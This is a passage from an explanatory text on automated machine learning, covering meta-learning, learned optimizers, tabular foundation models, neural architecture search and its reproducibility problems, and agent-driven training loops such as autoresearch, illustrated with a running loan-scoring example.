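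The saving depends on having past datasets that resemble the new one, and collecting a representative set takes a lot of resources. Reusing experience also means that software narrows the search space, which a person does in ordinary AutoML. If the best pair for the bank's table was among the 198 that the system dropped, the log of trials would not show it.

### A fixed list of configurations

In *Auto-Sklearn 2.0*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2020) explain why they stopped using meta-features. Computing them takes time, and their program failed on one track of an AutoML contest because this step exceeded the time limit. Many meta-features are not defined for missing values or for categorical data such as a borrower's occupation. The pipelines that worked best on the most similar datasets may also be nearly identical, so the search wastes trials on duplicates.

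The newer system starts every search from the same list of pipelines, called a portfolio. Its developers build the portfolio once, in advance. They run Bayesian optimization on each past dataset, collect the best pipeline from each, and test all of these pipelines on every past dataset, which produces a large table of errors. They rescale each dataset's errors so that 0 is the best result on that dataset and 1 is the worst, because otherwise the datasets with large errors would dominate the average.

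A greedy procedure then fills the portfolio. At each step it adds the pipeline that most reduces the average error, assuming that each dataset gets the best pipeline in the portfolio so far. Here is a small invented example with three past datasets:

| Pipeline | Credit cards | Car loans | Mortgages | Average alone | Average together with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: boosted trees | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.33 | – |
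| B: boosted trees, other settings | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| C: logistic regression | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| D: random forest | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The procedure picks A first because A has the lowest average. It then picks C, which has the worst average, because C does well on the one dataset where A fails. B is nearly as good as A but fails on the same dataset, so it adds little.

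Finding the best portfolio is computationally intractable for long lists, but Feurer and colleagues show that the greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the error reduction of the best portfolio of the same size. This guarantee applies to the past datasets, and only when the procedure chooses pipelines by their test errors there. It does not extend to a new dataset, which may be unlike all of them.

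When a user supplies a new dataset, the program runs through the portfolio in order and spends any remaining time on Bayesian optimization. Together with successive halving, the portfolio gave better results in 10 minutes than the first version of Auto-sklearn did in an hour. Because the two were tested together, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the portfolio.

Auto-sklearn 2.0 also selects the search policy, which most AutoML users choose themselves. It bases the selection for each new dataset on experience with past ones. The policy includes whether to compare pipelines on a single validation set or by cross-validation, and whether to stop weak candidates early. An analyst at the bank would therefore have to check which validation method the program had used before interpreting the validation error.

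### A learned starting point

A portfolio passes on settings, but each new model still learns its weights from scratch, which is a problem when data are scarce. Suppose a lender with branches in twenty countries opens in another and has records of only fifty finished loans there. A neural network with random starting weights would learn very little from them, but one that starts from suitable weights might need only a small adjustment.

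*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a method for finding such weights. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

In the inner loop, MAML takes a few examples from task $i$ and makes one or more gradient steps from the shared starting weights $\theta$. With one step of size $\alpha$, the adapted weights are

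$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta).$$

The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted model on other examples from the same task. It adds up these losses over a batch of tasks and changes the starting weights, with step size $\beta$, so that the total falls:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

The sum contains $L_i(\theta_i')$ rather than $L_i(\theta)$, so MAML searches for weights that give a low loss after the inner step, even if they give a high loss before it. A model with a single weight shows how much difference this makes. Suppose task A has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and task B has the loss $\tfrac12 \cdot 4(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$ and rises four times as steeply.

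Ordinary training on both tasks together minimizes the sum of the two losses. The derivative of the sum is $\theta + 4(\theta - 1)$, which is zero at $\theta = 0.8$. This is close to task B's optimum because B's loss rises faster than A's as $\theta$ moves away from each task's optimum.

Now allow one inner step of size 0.2. For a loss of the form $\tfrac12 c(\theta-a)^2$, the step multiplies the distance from the optimum $a$ by $1 - 0.2c$. It leaves 80% of the distance on task A and only 20% on task B. The total loss after the step is therefore

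$$\tfrac12(0.8\,\theta)^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4\,\big(0.2(\theta-1)\big)^2 = 0.32\,\theta^2 + 0.08\,(\theta-1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = 0.2$.

| Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Loss on A after the step | Loss on B after the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (ordinary training) | 0.40 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.208 |
| 0.2 (MAML) | 1.30 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

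MAML starts near task A because one step improves A less. Its total loss is more than three times that of ordinary training before the step and less than a third of it afterward. The starting weight also depends on the inner step size, so a user who adapted the model with a different step size would no longer start from the best weight.

The outer update takes a lot of computation because it includes how a change in the starting weights alters the inner step, which requires second derivatives of the loss. Finn and colleagues also tried an approximation that ignores this effect. In the example, it would settle at $\theta = 0.5$, with a total loss of 0.10 after the step, which is worse than full MAML but half the loss of ordinary training.

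Real networks have many layers, so MAML's success could have two explanations. The starting weights might make the whole network quick to change, or the early layers might already compute features that suit every task, so that only the last layer needs to change. Finn and colleagues described both possibilities in 2017. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) tested them by freezing layers during the inner loop and examining the networks' internal representations. The results strongly favored the second explanation, feature reuse. The paper also introduced ANIL, a simplified method that adjusts only the last layer in the inner loop. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that ANIL performs about as well as MAML on standard image tests with few examples.

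Those tests used new tasks that resembled the old ones. *Meta-ticket* reports that a method called BOIL does better than MAML and ANIL when the new tasks come from a different kind of dataset. BOIL does the opposite of ANIL, adjusting the early layers and freezing the last one. Reusing features unchanged may therefore work less well as the new task moves further from the old ones.

For the lender in the new country, feature reuse would mean that its fifty loans changed only a small part of the network. Almost everything else would be learned from borrowers in the other twenty countries. An analyst who checked the fifty loans for errors or bias would have checked very little of the data that shaped the model.

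### A learned update rule

MAML learns where training starts but keeps gradient descent as the rule for what happens next. Researchers call such a rule an optimizer. One optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$). Leaving out small corrections, it changes the weight by

$$-\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A person can work out from this formula how Adam will behave. If all the gradients become twice as large, for example, both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ double and the step stays the same.

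A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network $g_\omega$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_\omega\big(\nabla L(\theta_t), \dots\big).$$

The dots stand for anything else the designers feed in, such as earlier gradients or the current loss. The outer loop adjusts $\omega$, the weights of the small network, so that models trained with this network reach a low loss. In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. They applied the same network separately to each weight of the model being trained, so the optimizer can be used on a model of any size.

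*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest project of this kind. In VeLO, a tiny network with four units in each hidden layer computes the change to each of the model's weights. A much larger recurrent network sets the tiny network's own weights separately for each block of the model's weights, such as one layer's weight matrix. The larger network receives averages over the block, the training loss, and the fraction of training completed. The larger network, which needs more computation, therefore runs once per block instead of once per weight.

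To train VeLO, the Google researchers generated a wide range of learning tasks, including image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimizers. They measured success by the training loss at the end of each run. Computing an exact gradient through thousands of training steps tends to be unstable, since a tiny change in the optimizer can send the whole run in another direction. They estimated the gradient by experiment instead. The method draws a random change $\epsilon$, trains one model with the optimizer shifted by $+\sigma\epsilon$ and another with it shifted by $-\sigma\epsilon$, and compares the final losses $F$:

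$$\text{estimated gradient} = \frac{F(\omega + \sigma\epsilon) - F(\omega - \sigma\epsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\epsilon.$$

Averaging many such estimates shows which way to adjust $\omega$, but each one requires two complete training runs. The project used about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one of Google's machine learning chips for 333 years.

Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task in a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. On more than 85% of them, a single run with VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs with a close relative of Adam.

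VeLO's developers also reported where it failed. It did worse than ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and in runs of more than about 200,000 steps. Training was unstable on a language model with 8 billion parameters. VeLO also performed poorly when training continued beyond the planned number of steps or when another optimizer had partly trained the model. In one simulation, a four-legged robot that was supposed to learn to walk learned only to stand still. All these tasks differed greatly from the ones VeLO was trained on.

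Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, all with default settings, on four larger tasks from an industry benchmark. VeLO was not consistently better, and it was not faster at reducing the training loss. In ImageNet image classification, its training loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam, although its validation loss was the lowest of the six optimizers. It had the lowest training loss on a task with molecular graphs.

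Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. A user has to state in advance how many steps the training will take, and VeLO uses that number to adjust its updates. On one task, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only when they stated 75% of the real number of steps. On another, it did so only when they stated the full number. They suggest that the original results looked better because the 83 tasks resembled VeLO's training tasks, and because the original comparison on the industry benchmark included only Adam. Four tasks are too few to rank optimizers, but these results cast doubt on the argument that savings on a wide range of future tasks would justify the compute used to train VeLO.

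Later learned optimizers take much less computation to train. *Celo2* (2026) describes one that took 4.5 hours to train on a single graphics processor or the equivalent. It then stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those it had learned from. It also beat both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay). Its design was simpler than VeLO's, so VeLO's difficulties with large models were not due only to too little computation.

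Learned optimizers still struggle with long training runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that these optimizers often cannot compete with hand-designed ones, partly because researchers train them mainly on short runs. Their method devotes more of the computation to the later stages, where learned optimizers tend to fail. It substantially improved results on long runs with less than seven hours of processor time.

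Developers of large language models still use hand-designed optimizers. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls AdamW the standard. Its most prominent rival, Muon, is also hand-designed. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix rather than as separate numbers, and trains models with billions of parameters using roughly half as much computation as AdamW. Muon still needs tuning, and its best learning rate is well below one that suits AdamW.

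### Learning rules for agents that act

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. Nobody tells it which action was right, so the learning rule has to work out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. Most hand-designed rules do this with a value function, which predicts the total future reward from a given situation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function.

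Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) gave a much stronger answer in *Nature* with a learning rule called DiscoRL. Each game-playing program outputs its choice of action along with some extra predictions that have no meaning at first. A second network, the meta-network, receives these outputs and the rewards, and produces the loss that the program learns from. This loss determines how both the actions and the extra predictions should change. The meta-network, and therefore the learning rule, is random at the start.

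The outer loop trains many such programs at once, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. It measures how well they perform and adjusts the meta-network so that programs trained with it will do better. Developers can then keep the meta-network fixed and use it to train new programs in other environments.

The Google DeepMind researchers discovered a rule using 57 Atari games, then tested it on two collections of environments not used to discover it. They added those collections to the training set to discover a second rule, and tested both rules on three more games. The rules matched or beat the leading hand-designed ones on several hard benchmarks, and discovery worked better with more environments and more variety among them. The rules also worked for larger programs than those used to discover them. All the tests used games and simulations, so they don't show how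 well such a rule would train a language model or a robot.

Oh and colleagues then studied the extra predictions and found that some anticipated events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards or moments when the program would become less certain of its next action. Nobody had specified what these predictions should represent, and the researchers could find out only by analyzing the finished system.

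There are other ways to search for a learning rule, but Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point to a severe lack of comparisons between them. Among other options, they consider having a language model propose the rule as program code, which people can at least read.

### A network that learns from its input

Unlike all the methods above, a tabular foundation model makes predictions for a new task without being trained on it. The user gives it the whole training table, including the known outcomes, together with the new applicants. The network predicts the applicants' outcomes in one forward pass, meaning it computes its output once without changing its weights. Large language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

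The best-known system is TabPFN. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, which was trained on about 100 million artificial datasets. To make each dataset, a generator randomly chooses the number of rows and columns, then a causal graph, which is a network of variables in which some influence others. The variables have no names or real-world meaning, but one might affect two others, much as losing a job affects both a borrower's income and the chance of default.

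The generator feeds random numbers into the start of the graph and passes them along its links. Each link transforms the values, for instance with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise. Some variables in the graph become columns of the table and one becomes the outcome. Finally, the generator distorts some values and deletes others, so that the table has defects like those in real data.

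During training, the network predicts hidden outcomes in a synthetic table, and its weights are adjusted according to the errors. Those adjustments are the outer loop. The inner loop, where a conventional model would be trained, is just the forward pass. The developers trained the network only once, which took two weeks on eight ordinary graphics processors.

There is a statistical reason to expect good predictions from this procedure. The Bayesian way to predict an outcome $y$ for an applicant $x$ is to consider every mechanism $\phi$ that could have produced the training table $D$ and to weight each one by its plausibility. *From keypoints to classifications*, which applies TabPFN to medical screening, writes this as

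$$p(y \mid x, D) \propto \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(D \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi.$$

Here $p(\phi)$ is the prior, the probability of a mechanism before anyone has seen the data, and $p(D \mid \phi)$ is the probability that the mechanism would produce this table. The integral usually cannot be computed exactly. TabPFN approximates its value, using the generator of synthetic tables as the prior.

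Suppose the generator makes only two kinds of tables, equally often. In one kind 10% of borrowers default, and in the other 50% do. The network is given a table of three borrowers in which the first two defaulted and the third repaid. The 10% kind produces this sequence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the 50% kind with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. About 93% of the synthetic tables that begin this way are therefore of the 50% kind. The chance that a fourth borrower defaults is 0.93 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.1, or about 47%.

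TabPFN learns to approximate the result of this calculation without carrying it out. The same three borrowers would appear many times in its training data, and a default would follow in 47% of cases. An output of 47% gives the lowest average loss, so training pushes the network toward it. With a realistic generator, the same process approximates an integral over a vast number of mechanisms.

The example also shows the main weakness of the approach. If 80% of the bank's borrowers defaulted, the toy network's predictions should never rise above 50%, however many rows it was given, because no synthetic table had a higher default rate. TabPFN's actual generator produces a far broader range of tables, but the quality of its predictions still depends on how well those tables cover the kinds of structure found in real ones.

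Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, has extended both the generator and the network. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the largest tables on which each version has shown leading performance:

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

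Only TabPFN-3's limits are high enough for the Home Credit table, which has over 300,000 rows. The second version kept a separate representation of every cell and compared cells along both rows and columns, which required too many computing resources for large tables. TabPFN-3 first condenses each row into a single list of numbers, then compares whole rows. Prior Labs acknowledges that this early condensing can lose information when a table has very many rows and columns. The new generator also produces tables that change over time and test rows that differ from the training rows, as they would if the bank's borrowers changed.

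For classification, TabPFN-3 ends with a weighted vote of the training rows. If $y_n$ is 1 when past loan $n$ defaulted and 0 when the borrower repaid, the predicted probability of default is

$$p = \sum_n w_n\, y_n,$$

where the weights $w_n$ add up to 1 and are larger for past loans that the network represents as similar to the new application. By default, the system averages the predictions from eight differently prepared versions of the table. A paid version has a "thinking mode" that spends more computation on each prediction.

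These models now lead several benchmarks for tables. With one of them, the bank has no training run to log and no configuration to tune. Its model is a general network plus its own loan table, or a stored summary of that table, so retraining means supplying a new table. TabPFN-3 also handles part of the data cleaning. It marks each empty cell as missing and processes the mark along with the other values, so the analyst no longer has to choose between filling the gap, deleting the row and writing −1.

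### What an analyst can still read

Suppose again that a loan model refuses an unusual number of applicants who left the mortgage question blank. If the search started from a portfolio, the analyst can look up the winning pipeline and see how it treats blanks. The developers' table of errors also shows which past datasets led to that pipeline's inclusion in the portfolio, though those datasets may have been poorly chosen.

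Starting weights from MAML come with no such table. The harsh treatment of blanks might come from the bank's own loans or from another country's, and the weights don't show which. The analyst could test this by training the same network from random weights and comparing the two, though with only fifty loans the comparison might be inconclusive.

With TabPFN-3, the analyst can easily experiment by filling in the blanks, running the network again and seeing how the predictions change. In principle, the weights $w_n$ also show which past loans counted most toward a refusal, but not why the network treated those loans as similar to the application. The network learned that behavior from millions of synthetic tables, and it isn't written out in the code. Prior Labs can also convert the system into a set of decision trees for a particular dataset, partly for companies whose regulators require a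 familiar type of model. The trees keep most of the accuracy, but they are a separate model fitted to imitate the original.

A learned update rule is harder to examine, because it acts during training and leaves behind an ordinary-looking network. Metz and colleagues write that learned optimizers are often even more inscrutable than hand-designed ones, and that researchers have to study them as black boxes. They measured VeLO's steps and found that it takes small steps at the start and toward the end of training, although nobody had programmed it to. Step sizes differed by up to a factor of a million between blocks of weights. They also found that the training loss can stall or rise partway through a run that ends well. Engineers often treat a rising loss as a reason to stop and investigate, but that signal is less reliable with VeLO.

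A learned rule can be hard to interpret even when it is published. The weights of VeLO and of one DiscoRL rule are free to download, but nobody can work out from them how the rule will respond to larger gradients, as anyone can from Adam's formula. Researchers have occasionally studied a learned rule closely enough to write a short equation that does the same job. Without such an equation, developers know how the rule behaves only on the tasks where someone has tested it.

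## Can a program design the neural network itself?

A neural network's architecture specifies what each layer computes, how wide it is and which earlier layers feed into it. In most of the searches described so far, people fixed the architecture and the program adjusted other settings. Neural architecture search (NAS) lets a program choose the architecture too. Such programs have found networks that rival the best hand-designed ones, but people contributed more to each result than the early reports suggested.

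Neural architecture search (NAS) has three parts. The search space is a set of architectures. The search strategy determines which to try next. The performance estimate predicts how good an architecture would be after full training, ideally without the hours that full training takes. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) treats NAS as a special case of hyperparameter tuning, so the methods that tune a learning rate can often search for an architecture as well.

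### A network that writes networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. These networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They were convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters across the image. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of filters from four options each, which gives 64 combinations per layer and about 10²⁷ designs for a 15-layer network. The controller also chose skip connections, which carry a layer's output directly to a later layer, bypassing those in between.

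The program trained each design for 50 epochs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 validation images. The reward $R$ was the cube of that accuracy. After each batch of $m$ designs, the program moved the controller's weights $\theta_c$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\log p(d_k),$$

where $R_k$ is the reward for design $d_k$, $b$ is a running average of earlier results, and $p(d_k)$ is the probability that the controller writes that design, which is the product of the probabilities of its separate choices. Suppose $b$ is 0.73. A design with 92% accuracy earns a reward of 0.78, so every choice in it becomes more likely. A design with 85% accuracy earns 0.61, and its choices become less likely. The rule gives all the choices in a design the same credit, including any that did harm, which is one reason it needs so many designs.

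Zoph and Le's program trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took two weeks. That is 11,200 GPU-days, or about 31 years on one GPU.

The best design had 39 layers and a test error of 4.47%, against 3.74% for DenseNet, a leading hand-designed network. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which cut the error to 3.65%, though a newer version of DenseNet reached 3.46%. They had also decided where the two pooling layers, which shrink the image, could go, and had grouped the layers into blocks of three to keep the search manageable. After the search, they tuned the learning rate and other training settings with a small grid search.

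### Sharing weights and mixing operations

Most of that computing time went into training networks whose weights the program then threw away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which keeps them. One large network contains every operation and connection in the search space, and each candidate is a part of it. If two candidates use the same operation in the same place, they share its weights. The program alternates between training the shared weights on the training data and training the controller on validation results. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, under a thousandth of the GPU time of the earlier method. The winning design, retrained from scratch, had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10.

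DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, introduced, does without a controller. It searches for a cell, a small module that the final network repeats many times. Each connection in the cell could carry one of several operations, such as a convolution, pooling or "zero", which means no connection. DARTS doesn't pick one at the start. It computes all of them and takes a weighted average:

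$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of candidate operations and $\alpha_o$ is the score for operation $o$. Suppose convolution has a score of 1, and pooling and the zero operation each have a score of 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 1, so the mixture is 58% convolution, 21% pooling and 21% zero. Because a small change in a score makes a small change in the output, the program can improve the architecture by gradient descent. It could not do this if it had to choose a single operation.

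In the tuning formula, the scores $\alpha$ take the place of the configuration $\lambda$, the network's weights $w$ take the place of $\theta$, and the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$ takes the place of the validation error. Running the inner loop to the end for every change in $\alpha$ would take far too long, so DARTS looks only one training step ahead, much as MAML does. It changes $\alpha$ along the gradient

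$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi\,\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\, \alpha\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the size of that step, then updates $w$ and repeats. At the end it keeps the strongest connections, each with its highest-scoring operation other than zero. In the example it would keep the convolution and drop the pooling, although pooling had supplied a fifth of the mixture throughout the search. The final network is therefore not quite the one that the search evaluated, and it has to learn its weights from scratch.

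Liu and colleagues reported an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 after four GPU-days of search. One earlier system had reached 2.65% with 2,000 GPU-days, and another had reached 2.55% with 3,150. When Liu and colleagues instead adjusted $\alpha$ and $w$ together on all the data, with no separate validation data, the error rose to between 3.56% and 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% from random search.

### The comparison with random designs

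That random search had compared only 24 designs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same search space as DARTS and about as much computing time. One version, related to successive halving, stopped weak candidates early and evaluated more than 700 designs. The other used shared weights, which it trained on randomly chosen designs and used to score thousands more before retraining the best from scratch. The second column below gives the error on CIFAR-10, and the third gives the perplexity on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. Lower is better in both columns.

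| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as first reported | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, as first reported | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, run again by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

Most of DARTS's advantage over random search disappeared. The figures for shared weights are somewhat flattering, though, because Li and Talwalkar had adjusted that method's settings and repeat runs did worse. Six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% error, and a second run on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5.

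Li and Talwalkar also tried to reproduce earlier work, but they could not match ENAS's published perplexity of 56.3 using the code and final design its team had released. The team later released new code and results, which Li and Talwalkar did not check. Of 12 papers that had introduced NAS methods at leading conferences since 2018, none supplied everything needed to repeat the search exactly. All of them lacked the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

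Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared search methods with an even weaker baseline, random sampling. Random sampling draws a single design and returns it without trying any others, which is how *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes it from random search. Over ten draws, the random designs averaged 96.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO, averaged between 96.62% and 96.86%. On Penn Treebank, the random designs did better on average than those from DARTS and NAO, and about as well as those from ENAS.

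Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to shared weights. They built a space of only 32 designs for text, trained every design ten times, and compared the true ranking with the ranking under shared weights. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.004. In a space of image networks it was 0.195, which means that shared weights put two designs in the right order only about 60% of the time. When the search for image networks trained each candidate separately, it clearly beat random sampling. Sharing weights had made the search practical, but it had also removed much of the information needed to choose between designs.

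### How much the search space contributed

A random design can do this well only if nearly every design in the space is good. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, checked this by fully training 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The designs' accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. Even a search that always found the best of the 214 would have beaten the average by only about half a percentage point.

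The people who defined the search space had already done most of the design work by choosing the general layout of the cell, the number of cells and the list of operations. When Yang and colleagues replaced that list with a deliberately worse one, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. The training procedure mattered far more. Going from the plainest procedure to the most elaborate one raised accuracy by over three points, whereas the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. The team tested eight methods on five image datasets, and in 13 of the 40 combinations the searched designs did worse on average than random ones.

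Search can help more where designs differ more. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used a benchmark that records the accuracy of every design in its space. Picking the best of 2,000 random designs gave 93.66% on average, while the best design in the space reached 94.18%, a substantial gap at this level of accuracy. *NASTransfer* (2020) found that the choice of search method mattered more on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, than on small datasets. With one training procedure, DARTS reached 72.0% on ImageNet and NAO only 63.6%. But random search remains hard to beat, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes it as a strong baseline.

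### Searched designs in use

Search has been most useful where a network must be fast as well as accurate, because people find it hard to guess how a change will affect speed on a particular chip. Phones are the main example. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) uses MnasNet, an image network for phones, as one of its reference points. The search that produced MnasNet trained each of thousands of candidates from scratch. Google's widely used MobileNetV3 also came from a search, but engineers then redesigned some of the slowest layers by hand.

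People designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Searching for a replacement at full size would mean training many enormous models, so developers have used search to make existing models cheaper to run. Nvidia's Puzzle method starts with a trained language model. For each layer, it trains several substitutes that need less computation to imitate the original layer's output, and it also includes the option of removing the layer. It then calculates which combination should lose the least accuracy within given limits on memory and speed, and trains the assembled model a little further. Nvidia used Puzzle to reduce a Llama model from 70 billion parameters to 51 billion. Nvidia reported that the smaller model produced text 2.17 times as fast and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron project (2025) searched for the layers of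 a trained model that most need full attention, the computationally intensive step in which the model compares each word with all the earlier ones. In both projects, people supplied the original model and the list of substitutes.

### Language models that write the search space

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, design the search space itself. The model writes up to 160 networks as code, receiving results from short training runs as it goes. It also chooses the training settings, a job that AI agents increasingly do on their own. It then turns its best network into a template with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each slot. An ordinary evolutionary search, which makes small changes to good designs and keeps those that help, tries up to 160 combinations.

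The resulting networks beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, including some where experts had designed a network for the purpose. On ten tasks the language model's own network was already ahead before the search began. Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks ten times to see what the search added:

| Task | Average error before the search | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
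| Spherical (images projected onto a sphere) | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| CIFARTile (four photographs in one image) | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Chesseract (outcome of a chess game) | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals) | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Language (which language words come from) | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Darcy Flow (fluid in a porous material) | 0.57% | 0.66% |

The search helped significantly on the first three tasks but not on the others. The main results, which come from one run per task, make the search look more effective. In the single run on Spherical, the error fell from 45.1% to 38.7%.

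The search strategy again made little difference, with evolution and random search each winning on three of the six tasks. The search space mattered much more. On CIFARTile, random search over 160 designs in the language model's space gave an error of 11.3%. In einspace, a much broader space that people had built from basic operations, 1,000 random designs gave an error of 69.1%. Better training settings explain some of this gap. But when Jeong and colleagues retrained their final networks with einspace's settings, the networks still beat einspace's best designs on four of the six tasks.

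A search can fail to find any improvement if the search space is poorly written. On Darcy Flow, every alternative that Sonnet wrote for the most important layers kept the same core computation. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6, wrote some defective modules, and the search made its networks worse on five of the six tasks. All 17 tasks were small enough for a single older GPU, so they don't show whether a language model could design a better large language model.

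People still chose the tasks, the measure of success and the limits on slots and trials. They also supplied many of the ideas, because the language model had learned about architectures from published research. On Darcy Flow, three Claude models each proposed a Fourier neural operator, a type of network researchers had already invented for such problems.

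## What changes when an AI agent does the tuning?

Jeong and colleagues had a language model write a search space, which an ordinary program then searched. An agent, meaning a language model that plans, writes and runs code over many steps, can edit the training code directly without a written search space. Each edited version is then a trial, like each configuration in a grid search, except that nobody has listed the possible edits beforehand.

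### Edit, train, score, keep or revert

The best-known example is a small program that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes three files:

| File | Contents | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|
| prepare.py | Data preparation and the calculation of the score | Nobody |
| train.py | The network, the optimizer and the training loop | The agent |
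| program.md | Instructions to the agent in plain English | A person |

The agent edits train.py, which then trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU and produces a single score. If the score is better than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

The score is the number of bits per byte (bpb) that the model needs to encode text it has not trained on:

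$$\text{bpb} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Here $t_i$ are tokens, the chunks of text that the model predicts one at a time, $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and $B$ is the text's length in bytes. A four-byte token with a predicted probability of 1/16 adds four bits, or one bit per byte. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the score comparable if the model's vocabulary changes.

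The fixed training time makes very different edits comparable. A larger network may learn more from each step but completes fewer steps in five minutes, and the score reflects both effects. The drawback, Karpathy points out, is that results from different kinds of GPU are not comparable. The loop may also keep an edit that helps in the first five minutes but does harm in a longer run, a weakness it shares with successive halving.

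An agent that keeps or reverts one edit at a time can also miss changes that only work together. Suppose the current script scores 0.990, where lower is better. Doubling the network's width gives 0.993, because the learning rate is now too high, and lowering the learning rate alone gives 0.992. An agent that tries the two edits separately reverts both, even if the combination would have scored 0.984.

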